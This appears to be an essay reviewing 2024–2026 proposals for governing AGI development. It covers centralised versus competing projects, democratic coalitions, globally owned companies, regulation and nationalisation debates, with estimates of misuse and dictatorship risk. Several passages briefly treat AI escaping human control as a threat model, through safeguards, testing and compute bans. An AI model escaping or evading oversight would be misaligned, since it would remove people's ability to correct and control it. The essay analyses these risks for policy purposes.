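The main arguments for a centralised AGI project concern competition and theft. Companies that race each other have reason to neglect safety, and a promise to pause is hard to keep if rivals carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could apply one set of limits to all the most advanced work. It might also be harder to steal from. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models.

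Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but proposes safeguards in case the US government does. Any member of the technical staff who suspected extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run, as any worker can stop a Toyota production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Each major step, including any decision to give a model access to more systems, would need a supermajority vote from a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Staff who disagreed with the leadership could take their case to a panel anonymously, through a representative. She also recommends internal audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and plans for emergencies such as a theft, a foreign attack or a power grab inside the project.

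Most of these safeguards are for AI that escapes human control, and they do less to stop a government from misusing AI it does control. The board's vote on new permissions would help, since a president who wanted to use a model to watch the population would need the board's consent. But a dissent channel inside a secret project reaches only the people in charge of it. The Franck Report also objected through official channels in 1945, and the government bombed Hiroshima anyway.

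Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project might tolerate a higher risk of concentrated power than of irreversibly losing control of AI. Someone mindful of the mass violence states committed in the twentieth century might reject that trade-off, because a dictatorship with AGI could be just as hard to reverse.

### One project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, compares a single project with several competing ones. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*.

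Some researchers who study AI governance think a single Western project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could achieve some of the same reduction. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's computing power might widen the American lead and give the United States time to slow down when the technology became most dangerous, but it might also prompt China to pool its own. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would attract more serious attacks.

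They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. Without rivals, it would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the government, because one president can work much more closely with one project than with several.

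Forethought is quite uncertain but thinks that centralising AI development in a single project is probably harmful on balance. Its strongest argument is that safeguards on such a project might not last. Officials could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but a powerful project could later abandon those policies. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever the current policy is.

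The conclusion also depends on how dangerous AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project would cut this risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from AI is 5 percent, the project removes only 1 point and does more harm than good. If it is 50 percent, the project removes 10 points, which far outweighs the added risk of dictatorship.

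Competition can also encourage caution, in what Forethought calls "races to the top". OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which led Anthropic to search its own records, may be an example. But both companies kept developing more capable models, so the episode is only modest evidence that rivals will restrain each other.

Hadshar and Davidson think the details of either arrangement matter more than the number of projects. A central body could, for instance, do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies. Alternatively, companies could do all the work but need a license from a central body before training a much more capable model.

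### Sharing control among democracies

If one government can't be trusted with AGI, several might restrain each other. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI soon produces superintelligence and gains a large enough advantage to dominate the world. Whoever governed the project would then govern everyone, even if nobody had planned it.

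In that case, they argue, a government should lead the project. A privately built AGI would probably answer to the company's chief executive, or at best to its largest shareholders, and nobody designed company boards to exercise political power. But they also think a company is the least likely developer to end up ruling the world, because its government has an army and could take the company over. No authority has that power over a government. This is a strong reason to hesitate over their recommendation, and in a footnote they accept that governments face fewer checks than companies. They say only that the possibility of a world government makes government leadership more desirable, and that other considerations might outweigh this.

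Their main protection against tyranny is a coalition of democratic countries. They illustrate it with a simple model, in which any democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian impulses or even being a malevolent figure like Stalin or Mao. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all their leaders would want to is

*P* = 0.2^*n*

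With four countries, this comes to 0.16 percent.

The model assumes that leaders go wrong independently of one another. But democracies have sometimes failed together, as many European ones did between the world wars. Even a 2 percent chance that a shared crisis would make all four leaders go wrong at once would raise the risk to more than ten times the model's figure. The value of *n* also depends on the voting rules. MacAskill and Hadshar want to give countries different numbers of votes, partly so that the United States would agree to join. If the United States had most of the votes and a simple majority could decide everything, *n* would be one, and the protection would disappear. A country with all the data centres on its own territory might not need to win a vote.

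They would give authoritarian countries little formal power. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. They also argue that replacing one ruler with a government that represents hundreds of millions of people matters far more than then extending representation to all 8 billion.

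That argument concerns the diversity of moral views among the people in charge and has little bearing on the safety of everyone else. Most of the world would have no vote in the coalition, just as most past victims of democracies had no vote in them. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. It is hard to see what could make such assurances credible once the coalition could defeat everyone else.

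A related proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. MacAskill argues there that most of the benefit would come from giving an international project a monopoly on AGI development while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat began under temporary rules, and MacAskill and Hadshar want the same for AGI, because people will later understand the problem better and have AI to help them. The danger is that whoever is strongest when the temporary rules expire may refuse to share power under new ones.

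### Companies with owners around the world

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, has also suggested a way to avoid government ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies in which people and governments all over the world could buy shares. The host government, presumably the United States, would set safety rules and could halt dangerous work. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or tax away their profits.

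The shareholders are the main protection against a seizure. Wealthy and influential people in many countries, including the host country, would lose money if the government took the company, so they would have reason to oppose a seizure. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries. If the host government broke its promise, the other governments could seize the data centres on their territory. Rival powers would own part of the leading company, which might make them a little less desperate to overtake or sabotage it.

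Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a share *s* of the world's people own a project equally and nobody else owns any of it, the coefficient is 1 − *s*. For the United States this gives

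1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates the figure for ownership of the world's shares at about 0.90 to 0.92.

Both figures are close to the maximum, and the comparison conflates profits with power. An American with no savings can vote for the government that runs a national project but would have no vote in a company. Bostrom's example includes a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, which might go to founders and other important parties. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for poor people, but nothing would require them to.

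He distrusts a national project partly because only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and partly because AGI might make a coup easier. Spreading ownership might reduce both dangers, but only if the government kept its promises. Having Amazon and Google as investors did not stop the Department of War from threatening to compel Anthropic to supply AI on the government's terms, though rich shareholders may help a company survive such a dispute.

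Bostrom holds this view tentatively. He presents the model as an improved version of the current arrangement and intends it mainly for the period before superintelligence arrives. Its main practical advantage is that nobody has to negotiate a treaty first.

### Private development under public rules

Existing laws let governments regulate AI companies without owning them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the European Union's AI Act to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also restrains governments by forbidding them to score citizens on their social behaviour and limiting police use of live facial recognition in public places. However, it exempts military and national security uses, which matter most to anyone worried about mass killing.

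The American state laws mostly require openness. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws give officials information and the power to impose fines, which adds almost nothing to a government's capacity for violence. But they do little to stop a reckless company before it causes harm.

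Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported all three state laws but now thinks transparency is not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compares the most powerful models to aircraft, which need safety certification before they carry passengers. He proposes that independent testers check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or worsen these dangers by speeding up AI research. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

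Officials could use such a power to punish a company they disliked, so Amodei would limit it to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He also wants restraints on the government's own use of AI. Like Davidson and colleagues, he worries about automated armies that obey illegal orders, and he argues that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei named AI companies as well as governments among those who might abuse the technology. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that he fears autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that gives strategic advice. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that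 would make them more like autocracies. According to The Decoder, critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Large companies could indeed afford expensive safety tests more easily than small ones, but this doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, prefers to regulate later and less. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, but supported the less strict SB 53, partly because he had come to believe, after seeing newer models, that serious risks were closer. He worries that early rules are hard to undo and may lock in a bad arrangement. For example, rules written for large companies could destroy open-source AI, which anyone can download. He sees open-source AI as a check on those companies' power, and thinks a single AI company worth $50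 trillion would be a big problem for everyone else.

Harvard's Ash Center (2024) argues that in a democracy the public should decide whether to build AGI at all, but that a few people at a few companies are now making that choice for everyone. Safety rules, such as those for testing models, can't resolve this objection because they apply only after a project has begun without the public's agreement.

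### Keeping the power to stop

Open-source AI may disperse power, but it can also leave governments unable to stop a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

His argument starts from the difference between training a model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a government that deletes a dangerous model may be unable to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy.

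Barnett therefore describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computation. Governments would gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory, and inspect one another. The limit would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Estimates of the improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in less than two years at the faster rate.

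He lists 15 developments that could cause governments to lose control and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the creation or release of a dangerous model. This is a good argument for acting early, although a permanent dictatorship would be irreversible too.

A ban on training advanced AI gives a government no new weapon if the government is also bound by it. Barnett acknowledges that states may not want inspectors in their military data centres. If those centres were exempt, the ban would give governments exclusive use of the technology. An agreement to ban training would also have to restrict some research, and perhaps require regular interviews with scientists about their work, which a repressive government could easily abuse.

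### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about ownership. Ackerman, a journalist who has long reported on American wars and surveillance, bases his case for nationalisation partly on what AI researchers believe. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The public can't see inside the companies to judge whether such warnings are honest. If they are, leaving the decision to the companies' owners is very hard to defend.

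Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He unfairly reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller disasters legal, and California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. But it is reasonable to ask why a regulator should have to expect so many casualties before acting.

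The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett want to nationalise parts of the AI industry. They argue that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology and that a few companies could turn their wealth into political power. They also argue that the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data that trained the models. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out their case and then argues against it.

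Khanna replies that a government can restrict access to uranium but not to code already downloaded onto millions of laptops. He would have the state act as a referee. He thinks the case for nationalisation has some force only for the leading models, not for chip factories or the thousands of small companies that build products using AI. Even for those models, he expects government ownership to make AI slower to develop and less capable, though perhaps safer, a trade-off that someone who mainly fears a catastrophe might gladly accept.

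His point about uranium is right for models that anyone can download. It is much weaker for the next generation of models, because training them takes huge numbers of chips that only a few factories can make. Governments could control those chips somewhat as they control uranium. But that would let them regulate private companies, so it doesn't show that governments need to own those companies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes government ownership of AI companies on economic grounds. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, while a government owner would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. This is persuasive for ordinary products but less so for safety, which, as Nielsen pointed out, markets undersupply.

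Ackerman's complaint about secrecy is also a better argument for inspection than for government ownership. The American government owned the Manhattan Project, and the public knew even less about it than people now know about OpenAI.

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that partial public ownership has already begun, through subsidies, government contracts and small shareholdings. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Kalash sees why this attracts both sides, because the public would share in the profits and the companies would gain some political protection. That protection is also the danger, because a government that profits from a company may be reluctant to investigate it.

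Kalash would put any shares in a separate public fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no votes, no say in the models' answers and no duty to rescue a failing company. Such a passive holding would do little to increase the risk of state abuse or to improve safety.

### What the disagreements turn on

Mass killing by states plays only a small part in these proposals. MacAskill and Hadshar mention Stalin and Mao, but only as examples of the kind of person who might come to power. Bostrom draws on the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, Amodei on the constitutional limits that protect citizens from tyranny, and Thierer on earlier attempts to put communications technology under government control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio states the general concern most plainly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he writes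 that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse the power of AGI. The writers who argue from mass killing, such as Higgs and Tabarrok, are mostly concerned with state power in general.

People who fear concentrated power tend to propose spreading control of AI more widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025), for example, recommends distributing data centres and chip production among democracies and keeping the best models available to many parties. The historical record also shows who the victims are likely to be, which these designs often neglect. Board votes, company shares and coalition membership protect the people who have them, but foreigners and excluded minorities would often have none of these.

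Many of the remaining disagreements are about facts, such as how suddenly AI will improve. If the leading project could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, competition would not keep power dispersed for long, and the design of that project would matter enormously. If rivals usually caught up, several regulated companies would be much safer than a monopoly.

Researchers also disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Ball thinks the chance of a model going rogue is low, while Barnett takes the danger seriously enough to plan for a worldwide halt. Researchers at Forethought see no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several companies from foreign spies, but they admit they are not experts. The case for centralising would be considerably stronger if the government could protect only one project, or if China could not respond by speeding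 up its own work.

Finally, nobody knows whether governments will leave open the choice of who controls advanced AI. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing American laws seem to allow the government to take control of AGI as a military technology. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts disagree about how far the government could use one of the most important of these laws, the Defense Production Act, without the approval of Congress or the courts. Forethought doubts that a takeover is inevitable, because the government could get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely has good reason to design safeguards for a government project now, even if they hope it never happens, because officials who set one up in a crisis would have little time to do so.
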